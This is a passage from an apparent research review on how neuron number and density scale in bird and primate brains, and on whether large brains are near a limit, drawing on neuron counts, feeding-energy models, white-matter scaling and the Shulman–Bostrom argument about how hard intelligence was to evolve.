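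If a parrot and a typical mammal each had one billion neurons in the pallium and cerebellum together, then at these ratios the parrot would have about 615 million in its pallium and the mammal about 206 million. The parrot would have about three times as many pallial neurons even if its tissue were no denser than the mammal's.

This advantage multiplies the one from density. A grey parrot and a curassow have brains of almost the same mass, but the parrot has 2.4 times as many neurons overall and nearly eight times as many in the telencephalon. The telencephalon holds only 23 per cent of the curassow's neurons, while the parrot's share must be around three-quarters. The combined advantage over primates is harder to estimate. At the average ratios of twice the density and three times the share, a parrot would have six times as many pallial neurons as a primate with a brain of the same mass.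 But the pallium's share of brain neurons varies from 9 to 44 per cent among the primates in Zhang's comparison, so the factor depends heavily on the primate. Ströckens gives a factor of two for the pallium, which seems low if density and share both favour the bird.

*Parrots have evolved* also gives a ratio of 0.7 for "other birds", but that figure comes from the four remaining species in the 2016 sample, which have little in common. Galliforms have a lower ratio. Zhang's counts give about 0.55 in the California quail and 0.25, the mammalian average, in the curassow, the species with the largest brain. The cerebellum holds between 52 and 72 per cent of a galliform's neurons. Pigeons also have most of their neurons in the cerebellum, according to another Charles University thesis, *Evoluce komplexity a procesní a kognitivní kapacity mozku u vybraných obratlovců*.

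Even so, galliforms have more neurons in the pallium than many mammals do. The red-legged partridge has about as many neurons in its whole brain as a rat, but 60 per cent more in its pallium.

In mammals, the cortex and cerebellum usually gain neurons together, though the elephant is the main exception. Kverková and colleagues found no such link in birds. The core land birds, which include parrots and songbirds, gained neurons in the telencephalon without a matching gain in the cerebellum. After adjusting for brain size, neuron numbers in birds have evolved about three times as fast in the telencephalon as in the cerebellum. Kverková and colleagues suggest that flight may keep the number of cerebellar neurons within a narrow range, because a flying animal needs many of them but cannot carry a much heavier brain.

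### Why the neurons are so small

A brain can hold more neurons per gram only if the neurons, or the other cells around them, take up less room. In the account that Vanderbilt University published, Herculano-Houzel, a co-author of the 2016 counts, attributes the birds' small neurons to their wiring. Most neurons in these birds' brains connect only with nearby cells and stay small, and only a few grow the long fibres that reach distant regions. If most neurons had to reach across the whole brain, their fibres would lengthen as the brain grew, making the neurons larger. If only a small share have long fibres, the brain can add many more neurons without the average neuron growing much.

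Primates seem to limit their wiring in a similar way. The counts cannot test the explanation in birds, because the method destroys the connections.

The inference that the neurons are small is slightly less secure in birds than in mammals. In mammals it depends on non-neuronal cells being about equally dense everywhere. Zhang found that non-neuronal cells follow similar rules in all three groups of birds, but are markedly sparser in the telencephalon than in other parts of the brain, which is not the case in mammals. Non-neuronal cells make up only 21 to 37 per cent of the cells in a songbird's telencephalon and 31 to 41 per cent in a parrot's, against 48 to 71 per cent in a galliform's. Most of this difference is due to songbirds and parrots having more neurons, but part of the space for neurons in a bird's forebrain may come from having fewer glial cells than a mammal would have there.

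The layout of the tissue may also help. According to Zhang, the mammalian cortex is a sheet that cannot grow much thicker because the long dendrites that cross it carry signals passively and without insulation. Beyond a certain size, a mammal can enlarge its cortex only by spreading it out and folding it. The bird pallium is mostly made of clusters of neurons, which don't need to spread out this way, and a compact cluster keeps connected cells close together. It is unknown whether this explains any of the difference in density.

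Why birds evolved small, densely packed neurons is more speculative. Medical Xpress' *Research gives new meaning to the term 'bird brain'* (2016), a copy of the university's release, suggests that flight kept birds and their neurons small, or that birds kept an ancestral way of adding neurons that mammals lost. Later counts cast doubt on both ideas. Pigeons fly well, but according to preliminary data that Zhang cites, they have only slightly more neurons than galliforms. If dense packing were ancestral, living reptiles should show some trace of it, but they have fewer neurons for a given brain mass than either birds or mammals. The family tree reconstructed by Kverková and colleagues also places the dense packing of parrots and songbirds well after the origin of birds.

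### Birds and monkeys on one line

In 2016, Olkowicz and colleagues asked how many neurons a brain of a given mass contains. Kverková and colleagues, several of whom had worked on that study, asked when in evolution the relation between neuron number and brain mass changed. They counted neurons in 107 species of lizards, snakes and turtles and in 37 more birds, including 13 hawks, eagles, owls and falcons. They added published counts for 28 birds, 76 mammals and three other reptiles, for a total of 251 species.

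Kverková and colleagues placed the species on a dated family tree and fitted a model of how neuron numbers evolve. In the model, each lineage's neuron number varies at random but tends to return to a line that relates it to brain mass. Occasionally the line shifts, and all descendants of that lineage follow the new one. A computer search tried many arrangements of these shifts without assuming which branches they occurred on. The researchers kept the shifts that had a probability above 0.7 and affected more than three species.

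For the whole brain, this search found the four major shifts described earlier and none within the reptiles. The shifts at the origins of birds and of mammals were large. On average, a bird has 21 times as many neurons as a reptile of the same body mass, and a mammal has 20 times as many. The number of neurons in the telencephalon increased more in birds (17-fold) than in mammals (9-fold), while the number in the cerebellum increased more in mammals (69-fold) than in birds (45-fold).

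The team then tested which groups needed separate lines, using a regression that accounts for the relatedness of species. They merged two groups if separate lines did not fit the data significantly better than a shared one. Three lines remained for the whole brain. Reptiles have the lowest, most mammals share the middle one with birds outside the core land birds, and anthropoid primates (monkeys and apes) share the highest with the core land birds.

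The middle line fits the galliform counts well, since Kocourek and colleagues found that galliforms have about as many neurons as non-primate mammals of the same size. The shared top line is harder to reconcile with the 2016 result. If a parrot has twice as many neurons as a primate with a brain of the same mass, the two should be on different lines.

Kverková and colleagues also found that birds with large brains for their body size tend to have more neurons per gram than their brain mass predicts. Reptiles show the same tendency, as do the 11 primates in the sample (P = 0.02), but mammals as a whole do not (P = 0.25). In parrots and crows, both traits raise the neuron count. A common pheasant weighs slightly more than a blue-and-yellow macaw but has a tenth as many neurons, because the macaw's brain is 5.4 times as heavy and has 1.8 times as many neurons per gram. Kverková and colleagues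 interpret the combination of a relatively large brain and high neuron density as a sign of selection for more neurons, because a lineage whose bodies merely shrank would end up with a relatively large brain but no extra density.

### Why the two results differ

Most of the disagreement comes from how the second analysis treats relatedness. An ordinary comparison counts 24 parrots and songbirds as 24 independent pieces of evidence, so if nearly all of them have more neurons than the primate rule predicts, the evidence for a difference looks very strong. But if dense packing arose once, in a shared ancestor, most of those species inherited it and add little independent evidence. The regression that Kverková and colleagues used gives them less weight for this reason. Comparing core land birds with monkeys and apes then comes close to comparing two evolutionary events, which makes a twofold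 gap hard to distinguish from chance.

Their rule for merging groups also favours fewer lines. It joins two groups whenever the test for a difference gives a P value above 0.05, so groups whose densities differ can share a line if the data do not clearly separate them. The birds and primates on the top line range from about 136 million neurons to 86 billion, so a factor of two is not very large on the scale of the analysis. The raccoon has twice the expected number of neurons and is still grouped with the other mammals.

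The two analyses also compare different animals. The 2016 comparison set parrots and songbirds against primates in general. Kverková and colleagues left lemurs and galagos on the middle line, compared only monkeys and apes, the denser primates, with the birds, and added hawks, owls and falcons to the bird group. If those birds pack their neurons less tightly than parrots do, adding them makes the densities of the two groups more similar. The search hinted at a difference by picking out a separate change in telencephalic density in hawks and eagles, but the regression did not support it.

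Brain sizes barely overlap, either. The largest parrot brain in the counts weighs 21 grams, and most monkey brains are heavier, so a single line fitted to both groups mostly joins small bird brains to large primate brains. Species near the join fit it poorly. A capuchin monkey's brain is 2.5 times as heavy as a macaw's. With any exponent between 1.1 and 1.3, a capuchin on the macaw's line would have at least twice as many neurons as the macaw. The capuchin actually has 3.7 billion, only 18 per cent more than the macaw's 3.1 billion.

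Researchers had divided mammal and bird brains differently, leaving the striatum out of the mammalian telencephalon but including it in the avian one. Correcting for this and for missing olfactory bulbs, which process smell, raised the mammals' telencephalic neuron counts by an average of 5.5 per cent and left the grouping unchanged. Kverková and colleagues also compared the pallium alone, and monkeys and apes again grouped with core land birds. But this time they plotted the neurons against body mass. Two animals of the same weight may have equal numbers of pallial neurons in brains of very different sizes, so this comparison doesn't directly measure how tightly the neurons are packed.

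The 2016 comparison is the better guide to how many neurons a gram of brain can hold, because it compares birds with primates of the same brain mass and shows a difference in density in species after species. The Prague researchers still seem to accept its result. *Evoluce komplexity a procesní kapacity mozku u ptáků* (2023), a doctoral thesis from the same zoology department, states that neuron densities in parrots and songbirds exceed those in primates. The evidence is confined to brains of up to 21 grams. Within that range, it shows that the primate rule is not the limit for vertebrate brain tissue, although the bird brains lack a layered cortex.

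The 2022 analysis is the better guide to evolutionary history. It supports the view that monkeys and core land birds separately evolved higher neuron densities than their relatives, and that such increases are rare, though Kverková and colleagues warn that further sampling may reveal more. Parrots keep most of their lead in forebrain neurons even though they share a scaling line with other core land birds, because that lead depends more on where the neurons are than on how densely they are packed.

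## The case that brains still had room to improve

The argument that mammalian brains still had room to improve draws on four claims. The human brain fits the primate scaling rule, so the rule still held at the largest size primate brains reached. Parrots and songbirds pack their neurons more tightly than mammals do. Birds and primates reached similar abilities with differently organized forebrains, so neither forebrain looks like the one best design. Finally, great apes have fewer neurons than humans because they could not eat enough to support more, which would mean that ape brains stopped growing well short of any limit. Herculano-Houzel and her co-authors produced most of the evidence for these claims, and researchers interested in artificial intelligence drew the broadest conclusions from such evidence.

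### The top of the primate line

If primate brains were running out of room for neurons, the largest should have far fewer than the trend among smaller ones predicts. The whole human brain has only 8 per cent fewer. Herculano-Houzel argues in *In the Light of Evolution* that human abilities therefore don't require a special kind of brain. Among primates, absolute brain size is the best predictor of cognitive performance, and neuron number rises with brain size, so the human advantage may come from having the most neurons. If so, human ancestors mostly added more of the same tissue after they split from chimpanzees, and an even larger brain of the same kind might be cleverer.

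Herculano-Houzel doesn't draw that last conclusion, and the line alone isn't enough to support it. The rule holds up to the human brain, at 1.5 kilograms, and no living primate has a larger brain to test it on. The human cortex also fits less well than the whole brain, with a quarter to a third fewer neurons than the fitted rules predict. If cortical neurons matter most for intelligence, as Herculano-Houzel came to believe, the whole brain's good fit gives the conclusion little support.

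Fossils give another way to look for a plateau. From skull volumes and the primate rule, Herculano-Houzel and Kaas estimated 27 to 35 billion neurons in *Australopithecus* and *Paranthropus*, 62 billion in *Homo erectus*, and 76 to 90 billion in *Homo heidelbergensis* and Neanderthals. These estimates assume the rule, so they can't test it, but the volumes can be compared without it. *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* (Cornélio, de Bittencourt-Navarrete and colleagues, 2016) lists 510 to 650 cubic centimetres for *Homo habilis*, 1,100 to 1,370 for *Homo heidelbergensis*, 1,200 to 1,500 for Neanderthals and 1,250 to 1,400 for *Homo sapiens*. The paper describes the expansion as linear over time, but the last few entries barely rise. Brains roughly doubled and then seem to have largely stopped growing several hundred thousand years ago. Anyone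 who thinks larger brains would have remained beneficial has to explain this apparent halt.

### Room to pack neurons more tightly

Herculano-Houzel told Vanderbilt University that the bird counts show there is more than one way to build a larger brain. Neuroanatomists had thought that neurons must get larger as brains do, and Herculano-Houzel thinks parrots and songbirds avoid this because their wiring is mostly local.

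Like Zhang, Tecumseh Fitch, a co-author of the 2016 bird study, stresses that a layered cortex can gain neurons only by spreading sideways, while the clusters in a bird's brain can gain them without doing so (University of Vienna, *Birds Pack More Neurons into Smaller Brains*, 2016). Spreading moves the neurons further apart, so they need longer and thicker connections. In humans these connections, the white matter, take up almost half the space.

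The white matter figure also limits how much this explanation can account for. If long connections fill almost half of the human cortex, removing all of them would not quite double its density, and its distant parts could no longer communicate. White matter takes up a smaller share of small brains, because it grows faster than grey matter as the cortex gains neurons. Under Fitch's account, the space saved would therefore be largest in brains far bigger than any bird's, so birds can't be used to test the account at those sizes.

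A different kind of evidence suggests that scaling rules are not fixed. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues treat brain mass as the product of two things that evolution can change separately, the number of cells and their average size. They found that the rules had changed in different groups for different parts of the brain:

| Part of the brain | Groups that left the rule shared by the others |
|---|---|
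| Cerebral cortex | Primates |
| Cerebellum | Primates; moles and shrews |
| Rest of brain | Even-toed hoofed mammals |

In their account, primates branched off when some change nearly stopped cortical neurons from getting larger as their number increased. That makes the steep non-primate rule look more like an inherited pattern of brain growth that a lineage can abandon than a physical law. This would be stronger evidence if such changes were common, but Kverková and colleagues found only the four major ones described earlier. Even with those changes, neuron density across mammals, birds and reptiles still falls as brains get larger.

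### Two kinds of forebrain

Crows, which lack a layered cortex, do about as well as some primates on cognitive tests. The research project AI Impacts explored what follows from this in Tegan McCaslin's *Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence* (2019). If primates were much cleverer than birds with the same number of neurons, the primate design would be special, and evolution would have been limited more by a lack of good designs than by neurons or energy. If the two perform alike, at least two designs work. McCaslin adds, more speculatively, that working brain designs may be "fairly easy to come by" once an animal has enough neurons or enough energy to run them. A small survey by AI Impacts weakly favoured equal performance.

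Two successful designs show that more than one can work. They are weak evidence of how common working designs are, because nobody knows how many different designs have evolved. Birds and mammals also inherited the same hindbrain, midbrain and probably basal ganglia. The excitatory pyramidal cell, the most abundant neuron in the mammalian cortex, is also common in the bird pallium and dates back to an early vertebrate. The *NSF Workshop Report* describes parallels in how circuits are organized in the two forebrains. The designs may therefore be two versions of one solution. McCaslin's counterexample is the octopus, which behaves cleverly and shares none of these brain structures with vertebrates.

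Primates can exceed the level of performance that parrots and monkeys share, so the similarity doesn't mean that both designs have reached a common ceiling. Macaws and squirrel monkeys each have a little over three billion neurons, while humans, whose brains follow the same general plan as the monkey's, have 86 billion and are far more capable. That shared level might still be the ceiling for birds. AI Impacts lists several possible reasons why no bird has a larger brain, including the weight limits of flight, a lack of suitable niches, chance, and the possibility that the bird design doesn't scale any further.

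### What a primate can afford to eat

Gorillas can weigh three times as much as humans, but their brains are a third of the size. If a bigger brain is useful and primates can build one with few extra resources, we would expect gorillas to have evolved one. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel (2012), in *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons*, argue that gorillas could not spend enough time eating to fuel a bigger brain.

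Their model compares the energy an animal needs with the energy it can collect. For the body they use Kleiber's law, which puts the resting energy need of a mammal weighing *W* kilograms at 70 *W*<sup>0.75</sup> kilocalories a day. For the brain they use the finding in Herculano-Houzel's *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* (2011) that energy use rises in proportion to the number of neurons, whatever their size, at about 6 kilocalories a day per billion neurons. A human brain therefore uses about 516 kilocalories a day.

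To estimate intake, they took 11 non-human primates, from the marmoset to the gorilla, and divided each species' daily need by the hours it spends feeding. Intake per hour came out as 25.352 *W*<sup>0.526</sup>, from about 10 kilocalories in a marmoset to 335 in a gorilla. An animal that feeds for *H* hours a day and has *N* neurons breaks even when

$$H \times 25.352\,W^{0.526} = 70\,W^{0.75} + 6\times10^{-9}\,N$$

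The result depends on the two powers of *W*. A bigger animal eats faster, but its energy needs grow faster still. Very small animals collect too little food to support many neurons, very large ones use nearly all their energy on their bodies, and the possible number of neurons peaks at a weight in between. A primate that feeds for eight hours a day can support at most 53 billion neurons, at a weight of 24 kilograms. With ten hours, the most gorillas manage, the limit is 113 billion at 64 kilograms. The table applies the formula to several species, assuming a weight of 60 kilograms for *Homo erectus* and 70 for modern humans.

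| Species | Body (kg) | Neurons (billions) | Hours of feeding a day on raw food |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 38 | 34.7 | 7.4 |
| *Paranthropus boisei* | 41 | 32.8 | 7.4 |
| *Homo habilis* | 33 | 40 | 7.5 |
| *Homo erectus* | 60 | 62 | 8.6 |
| Gorilla | 125 | 33.4 | 8.8 |
| *Homo sapiens* | 70 | 86 | 9.3 |

Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel consider feeding for more than about eight hours a day unsustainable for long, because apes also need time to nest and socialize, and because orangutans already lose weight when fruit is scarce. For a gorilla to have a brain weighing 2 per cent of its body, as humans do, it would need another 122 billion neurons, which would require 733 more kilocalories and over two more hours of feeding a day. The early hominins, at around seven and a half hours, were already near the limit. *Homo erectus* and its successors exceeded it, and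 the proposed explanation is cooking, an idea the primatologist Richard Wrangham had put forward earlier. Cooked food is easier to chew and digest and yields more energy, so it could support more neurons and free time to use them.

### How well the feeding model holds up

The model's match with the feeding times of baboons, chimpanzees and orangutans is weaker support than it looks, because Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel calculated hourly intake by assuming that each species eats just what it needs in the hours it feeds. Putting that intake back into the formula is bound to return roughly the same hours. Even so, the gorilla fits badly. Field studies put its feeding time at 7.8 hours a day, but under the formula an animal that feeds for eight hours cannot weigh more than 115 kilograms, even if its brain needed no energy. Gorillas also eat a lot of leaves, which yield few calories, and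 National Geographic pointed out that this alone might explain why their brains are not bigger.

Cornélio and colleagues object that the link between body weight and hourly intake comes from primates that live mostly on plants, whereas early hominins probably ate more meat. They let intake per hour vary independently of weight and raise their estimate of the body's needs from 70 to 103 *W*<sup>0.75</sup> kilocalories a day to allow for activity. By their formula, a 70-kilogram human with 86 billion neurons needs about 3,000 kilocalories a day. Getting that much takes 12 hours at 250 kilocalories an hour, 6 hours at 500 and 4 hours at 750. In their model, foraging efficiency therefore matters much more than body weight.

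They also calculate that a 110-kilogram gorilla could go from 33 to 60 billion neurons by losing 10 kilograms, and conclude that a trade-off between body and brain is unlikely. But losing weight to support more neurons is still a trade-off, even if the loss is small. How much weight the gorilla must lose depends on whether a lighter gorilla gathers food more slowly. In the 2012 formula it does, and a gorilla that shrank from 125 to 100 kilograms while feeding for the same 8.8 hours a day could support only about 48 billion neurons.

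Cornélio and colleagues make a better case against the idea that cooking made brain expansion possible. The oldest strong evidence that hominins controlled fire, from Gesher Benot Ya'aqov in Israel, is about 790,000 years old, and brains had been expanding for more than a million years by then. Fires can leave few traces, so earlier cooking remains possible, but the archaeological evidence doesn't support it. Cornélio and colleagues also fed mice raw or cooked beef for four days, and cooking did not increase the energy the mice got from it. The experiment was short and tested only one food in a small rodent, so it doesn't show whether cooking increases the energy available from starchy roots.

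Both groups think that energy from food limited how many neurons an ape could have, and that human ancestors found a way to get more of it. If they are right, an ape's brain size reflects how much energy apes could get from food, so it doesn't show what a primate brain can do. It hardly matters for this argument whether the extra energy came from cooking, meat or better foraging.

If more neurons had remained useful, brains should have kept growing once human ancestors had better food, but the fossil volumes suggest that they didn't. Doubling the human number of neurons would take another 516 kilocalories a day, which is a lot for a forager but little for anyone with a modern diet. Food may still have been scarce enough to limit growth. Another possible limit is the mother's energy supply during pregnancy and early childhood, which *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental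 plasticity* describes as the best-supported constraint for large-brained apes and humans. Under either explanation, brains still had room to improve. But brains would also have stopped growing if extra size no longer made them much cleverer, and the feeding model can't show which explanation is right.

### Hard steps and artificial intelligence

Evolution did not select for intelligence as such. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that greater intelligence often requires more energy or slows maturation, that much of natural selection acts on other traits, such as immune systems, and that it can get stuck on a design that is only locally best. These points make it plausible that better brains were possible. The paper's main question, however, was how hard human intelligence was to evolve, since several authors had argued that if blind evolution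 could produce it, engineers should be able to as well.

The fact that intelligence evolved on Earth is almost no evidence that it was likely to. Even if it arose on only one planet in 10<sup>1000</sup>, everyone able to ask the question would live on such a planet. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect. It guarantees that observers will find intelligence in their own ancestry, but not in distantly related animals such as crows and octopuses. The last common ancestor of humans and crows lived about 300 million years ago, and that of humans and octopuses, a tiny wormlike creature, lived at least 560 million years ago. Yet octopuses use tools, and a crow named Betty, without any training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food. So the evolution of that much intelligence from a simple nervous system was probably not a fluke.

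Crows and octopuses are a long way from human intelligence, and their brains may rely on methods that don't scale. Shulman and Bostrom compare such methods to chess programs, which beat people at chess but are no use as a starting point for general intelligence. Shulman lists the remaining possibilities in a set of slides. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily, there may be one very improbable step between crows or chimpanzees and humans, or the common ancestor may by luck have had a nervous system that was unusually easy to extend.

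The timing of evolution helps to narrow this down. A hard step, in this argument, is one that would take longer on average than a planet stays habitable. The economist Robin Hanson illustrates the idea with someone who has an hour to pick several locks by trial and error. If you hear only about the successes, a lock that normally takes a million years will seem to have taken about as long as one that normally takes ten hours, and the time left over at the end will be about as long as the gaps between the hard locks. The chance of getting through *n* hard steps in time *t* grows as *t*<sup>n</sup>, so among planets where intelligence appears before time runs out, the share where it appears as early as it did on Earth is roughly

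$$\left(\frac{4.5}{4.5 + 1.1}\right)^{n}$$

where 4.5 billion years is the Earth's age and 1.1 billion is the time it has left. For three hard steps this is about one half, for seven about a fifth, and for thirty about one in 700. A long list of hard steps is therefore unlikely, and Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one occurred in the six million years since humans and chimpanzees shared an ancestor.

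This fits the view that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain, since adding neurons by an existing rule doesn't require a series of unlikely changes. But a single hard step would undermine that view if it was what made human thought different. The argument from crows also depends on the self-sampling assumption, under which people should reason as if they were drawn at random from all observers of some kind. The rival self-indication assumption favours hypotheses on which more observers exist, and under it human existence alone is strong evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Shulman and Bostrom don't settle on either assumption.

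They are also careful about extending the argument to machines. Even if evolution found human intelligence without much luck, we can't conclude that engineers will too unless they are good at this kind of search, and the evidence for that has to come from outside biology. Their conclusion is about machines as capable as humans, so it leaves open how far above that level any brain or machine could go.

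AI Impacts approaches the same question through neuron counts. If many designs work once there is enough hardware, then hardware was the bottleneck for evolution, and engineers might find good designs fairly easily too. That depends on working designs being common, which two examples can't establish. Shulman and Bostrom also raise the possibility that an early type of nervous system might spread into every niche and leave no opening for a better one later. In that case, brains could have had a lot of room to improve that no lineage could use. Engineers could get stuck in the same way, but they can more easily abandon a design and start again.

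## The case that large mammalian brains are near a limit

The main argument for a limit concerns axons, the fibres that carry signals between neurons. A brain with more neurons needs more axons, and they have to be longer and thicker. If the wiring grows faster than the number of neurons, each new neuron adds less than the one before, and beyond some size more neurons may add nothing. Douglas Fox sets out this argument in *The Limits of Intelligence* (Scientific American, 2011), where he notes that signals take more than 100 times as long to cross an elephant's brain as a honeybee's.

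### Why each added neuron brings less

Think of the cortex as a set of *U* small processing units. If each unit sent a fibre to every other, the number of connections would be

$$C = U(U-1)$$

and three times as many units would need about nine times as many connections. Real brains make do with less. Hofman (2014), in *Evolution of the human brain*, estimates that the human cortex has three times as many units as a rhesus monkey's and six times as many myelinated axons, the long fibres with a fatty insulation called myelin. A human unit therefore has about twice as many connections as a monkey unit but reaches a smaller share of the cortex. By Hofman's estimate it connects directly to about a thousand others, so a signal needs about two steps to get from one unit to another.

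Even this thinner wiring takes up a greater share of larger brains. Across monkeys, apes and humans, the volume of grey matter, which contains the cell bodies and local connections, grows as brain volume to the power 0.985 and that of white matter to the power 1.241, so a brain ten times larger has about 10 times as much grey matter and 17 times as much white matter. White matter makes up 9 per cent of a pygmy marmoset's brain and about 35 per cent of a human's, and Hofman projects that it would fill about half of a 3,000-cubic-centimetre brain. *Frontal White Matter Volume Is Associated with Brain Enlargement* cites work by Zhang and Sejnowski showing that white matter outgrows grey matter in all mammals.

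Larger brains have a larger share of white matter, but their cortex is still less well connected. *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity*, a study of primates whose brains differ up to 350-fold in size, found that larger brains have a smaller fraction of the possible connections, especially long ones, and that signals take longer routes. Larger brains also have more tightly connected local clusters and more asymmetry between left and right. Neuroscientists used to regard this kind of specialization as a mark of intelligence. Mark Changizi, a theoretical neurobiologist, told Scientific American that it may just be how a big brain compensates for having too few long connections.

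Distance also slows signals between brain regions. A brain with 2.5 times the volume is about 36 per cent wider, so signals take 36 per cent longer to cross it unless the axons carry them faster. According to Vijay Balasubramanian, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use but speeds up its signals by only about 40 per cent. At that rate, an axon would have to be 1.8 times as wide to make up for the extra distance. Because it would also be 36 per cent longer, it would take up 4.6 times as much space in a brain only 2.5 times as large.

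Jan Karbowski, a computational neuroscientist, applies the same reasoning to the corpus callosum, the bundle of axons that joins the two halves of the brain. If it grew fast enough to keep both connectivity and signal travel time constant, it would push the halves apart and cancel any gain in performance. Axons do get thicker in larger brains, but not enough to prevent longer delays.

Myelin weakens this argument. Signal speed in myelinated axons rises roughly in proportion to width, so an axon widened to keep its travel time constant takes up about the same share of a large brain as of a small one. Hofman cites work by Wang and colleagues showing that white matter shifts towards thick myelinated axons as brains grow, and that the fastest of these carry signals across the cortex in 1 to 5 milliseconds. A large brain can therefore keep its most important routes fast, but it doesn't have room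 to do this for all of them.

Some evidence suggests that the speed of these routes matters for thinking. In 2009 Martijn van den Heuvel and colleagues found that people whose brain areas communicate through fewer intermediate areas tend to have higher IQs, and a group including Edward Bullmore found a similar link with working memory in 29 healthy people. Both results are correlations among people with brains of roughly the same size, so we can't use them to estimate how much slower routes would impair thinking in a much larger brain.

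Primate neurons also stay small and close together in larger brains, which keeps the wiring shorter than in other mammals' brains of similar size. The case for a limit is therefore much stronger for a cow or an elephant than for an ape, and in apes it rests mostly on white matter.

### Hofman's models

Hofman used the growth of white matter to estimate the largest useful size for a primate brain. The model appeared in 2001 in the chapter *Brain evolution in hominids*, and the 2014 review restates it. It divides the brain into cortical grey matter, white matter and everything else, which Hofman calls the subcortical volume. If *V* is brain volume in cubic centimetres, the subcortical volume *S* is what the other two leave over:

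$$S = V - 0.505\,V^{0.985} - 0.0628\,V^{1.241}$$

Hofman measured the exponents, and the two constants follow from the results he gives. In a small brain, each extra cubic centimetre is divided among all three parts. White matter takes a larger share as the brain grows, and at 3,575 cubic centimetres the cortex and its white matter take all of each addition. The subcortical volume peaks at that brain size, at 366 cubic centimetres. Humans have about two-thirds of that. In still larger brains the subcortical volume would shrink as the cortex and its white matter grew, reaching zero at about 8,750 cubic centimetres.

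Hofman takes the maximum, about 3,500 cubic centimetres or two to three times the human volume, as the size at which processing capacity stops growing. The 2014 review also describes two earlier estimates. Prothero and Sundsten (1984) looked at the folds of the cortex, which can exchange fibres with the white matter only through the opening at their base. Cochrane, Winter and Hardwick (1995) modelled how much information a human-type brain could process per second, given its connections and the speed of its axons.

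| Model | What reaches its maximum | Brain size at the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Prothero and Sundsten | Total area of the openings at the base of the folds | 2,800 cm³ |
| Cochrane, Winter and Hardwick | Information processed per second | About twice the human volume |
| Hofman | Subcortical volume | About 3,500 cm³ |

Three models built on different quantities agree to within a factor of about 1.3, which is some support for an optimum in this range. Cochrane and colleagues put the human brain only 20 to 30 per cent below the optimum. If so, doubling its volume would raise its capacity by only 25 to 43 per cent.

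Hofman doesn't think heat, energy or childbirth would stop brain growth before wiring does. A human brain produces about 15 watts, and blood flow could increase to cool a larger one. Cochrane and colleagues calculated that heat and energy alone wouldn't limit the brain until it was at least ten times its present size. Hofman also argues that a larger adult brain wouldn't necessarily require a radical change in growth before and around birth. His position differs from the view that food supply limited brain size, and it implies that humans stopped well short of the size at which wiring becomes the deciding limit.

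Hofman's model is weakest in the step from subcortical volume to processing capacity, because it has no equation for capacity. Hofman argues that very large primate brains might integrate information less well despite having more cortical neurons, but gives no measurement of this. A brain at the supposed maximum would have about 2.5 times as much cortical grey matter as a human's. The peak is also shallow, since a brain of 5,000 cubic centimetres would still have 90 per cent of the maximum subcortical volume.

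The location of the peak depends heavily on how fast white matter grows. Hofman's exponent of 1.241 has a standard error of 0.020. If the curve's value is held fixed for a monkey's brain of 100 cubic centimetres, raising the exponent by one standard error puts the peak at about 2,500 cubic centimetres, and lowering it by one puts the peak at about 5,400. Other data suggest an even lower exponent. *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity* found that white matter rises from about a third of the cerebrum in smaller primates to 48 per cent in humans, which makes it grow as roughly the 1.1 power of grey matter, compared with the 1.26 implied by Hofman's figures. The lower power would move the peak to a brain tens of thousands of times larger than a human's, which would make the model useless for real animals. Hofman also cites a power of 4/3 from other work, so the higher values may be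 right, but the peak's location is too uncertain to show how close humans are to it.

The model also assumes what Hofman calls "constant design". It extends the curve for living monkeys, apes and humans to brains that no primate has ever had, though Hofman accepts that new structures or more specialized areas might evolve. Elephants and several whales already have brains larger than 3,500 cubic centimetres, and the elephant's has far more subcortical tissue than the model allows for a primate. These brains don't refute a model of primates, but they do show that its geometry doesn't hold for all mammals.

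### Dicke and Roth's measure of capacity

Ursula Dicke and Gerhard Roth, neurobiologists at the University of Bremen, start from behaviour and look for a property of the brain that ranks animals in the same order as most researchers rank their intelligence. Their *Evolution of the brain and intelligence* (2005) proposed the number of cortical neurons together with the speed at which axons conduct signals. *Evolution of the brain and intelligence in primates* (2012) added synapses, the contact points between neurons.

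Dicke and Roth's *Neuronal factors determining high intelligence* (2016) gives the fullest version of this argument. Thompson (2016) published long extracts from it on a blog. The paper combines the number of cortical neurons, their packing density, the distance between them and conduction speed into a measure it calls information processing capacity. Humans rank first on this measure, followed by great apes, Old World monkeys and New World monkeys. Elephants and whales rank much lower because their cortex is thin, its neurons are sparsely packed and their axons conduct signals slowly.

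Roth and Dicke (2017) explain in *Evolution of Cognitive Brains* that how quickly one neuron can pass a signal to another depends on the distance between them, the speed of the axon and the time needed to cross the synapse. The time to cross the synapse is much the same in all mammals. Dense packing shortens the distance, and thick myelin, which primates have and elephants and whales lack, raises the axon's speed. A chimpanzee's cortical neurons therefore exchange signals much faster than an elephant's, though the two animals may have similar numbers of them.

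The spacing between neurons depends on the cube root of their density, so a large difference in density makes a much smaller difference in distance. Roth and Dicke give about 75,000 neurons per cubic millimetre of grey matter for a marmoset, 25,000 to 30,000 for gorillas and humans, and 6,000 to 7,000 for whales and elephants. The average spacings are roughly 24, 33 and 54 thousandths of a millimetre. An elephant's neurons are about four times as sparse as a human's but only about 1.6 times as far apart. Most of the proposed difference in capacity would therefore have to come from the axons and the number of neurons.

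Roth and Dicke give no formula, so nobody can calculate a species' capacity and compare it with a test score. They chose the ingredients partly because neuron numbers alone ranked elephants and whales wrongly, so the better fit is weak evidence for their measure. Their ranking of species by intelligence is also uncertain. In tests of whether animals know when they are unsure of an answer, rats, macaques and dolphins succeeded, while capuchin monkeys, which Roth and Dicke place close to the great apes, failed.

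Capuchins seem to show falling returns directly. Roth and Dicke say that small monkeys with little more than a billion cortical neurons match great apes in some tasks, although the apes have four to six times as many. They attribute this to the monkeys' denser cortex. If so, several billion extra neurons added surprisingly little to the apes' abilities. But humans are far more capable than gorillas, with about the same neuron density and only two to three times as many cortical neurons, going by the higher estimates for both. Roth and Dicke attribute part of this lead to language, which they call an "intelligence amplifier". Whether the step from apes to humans is a real exception to falling returns depends on how much of the lead is due to language.

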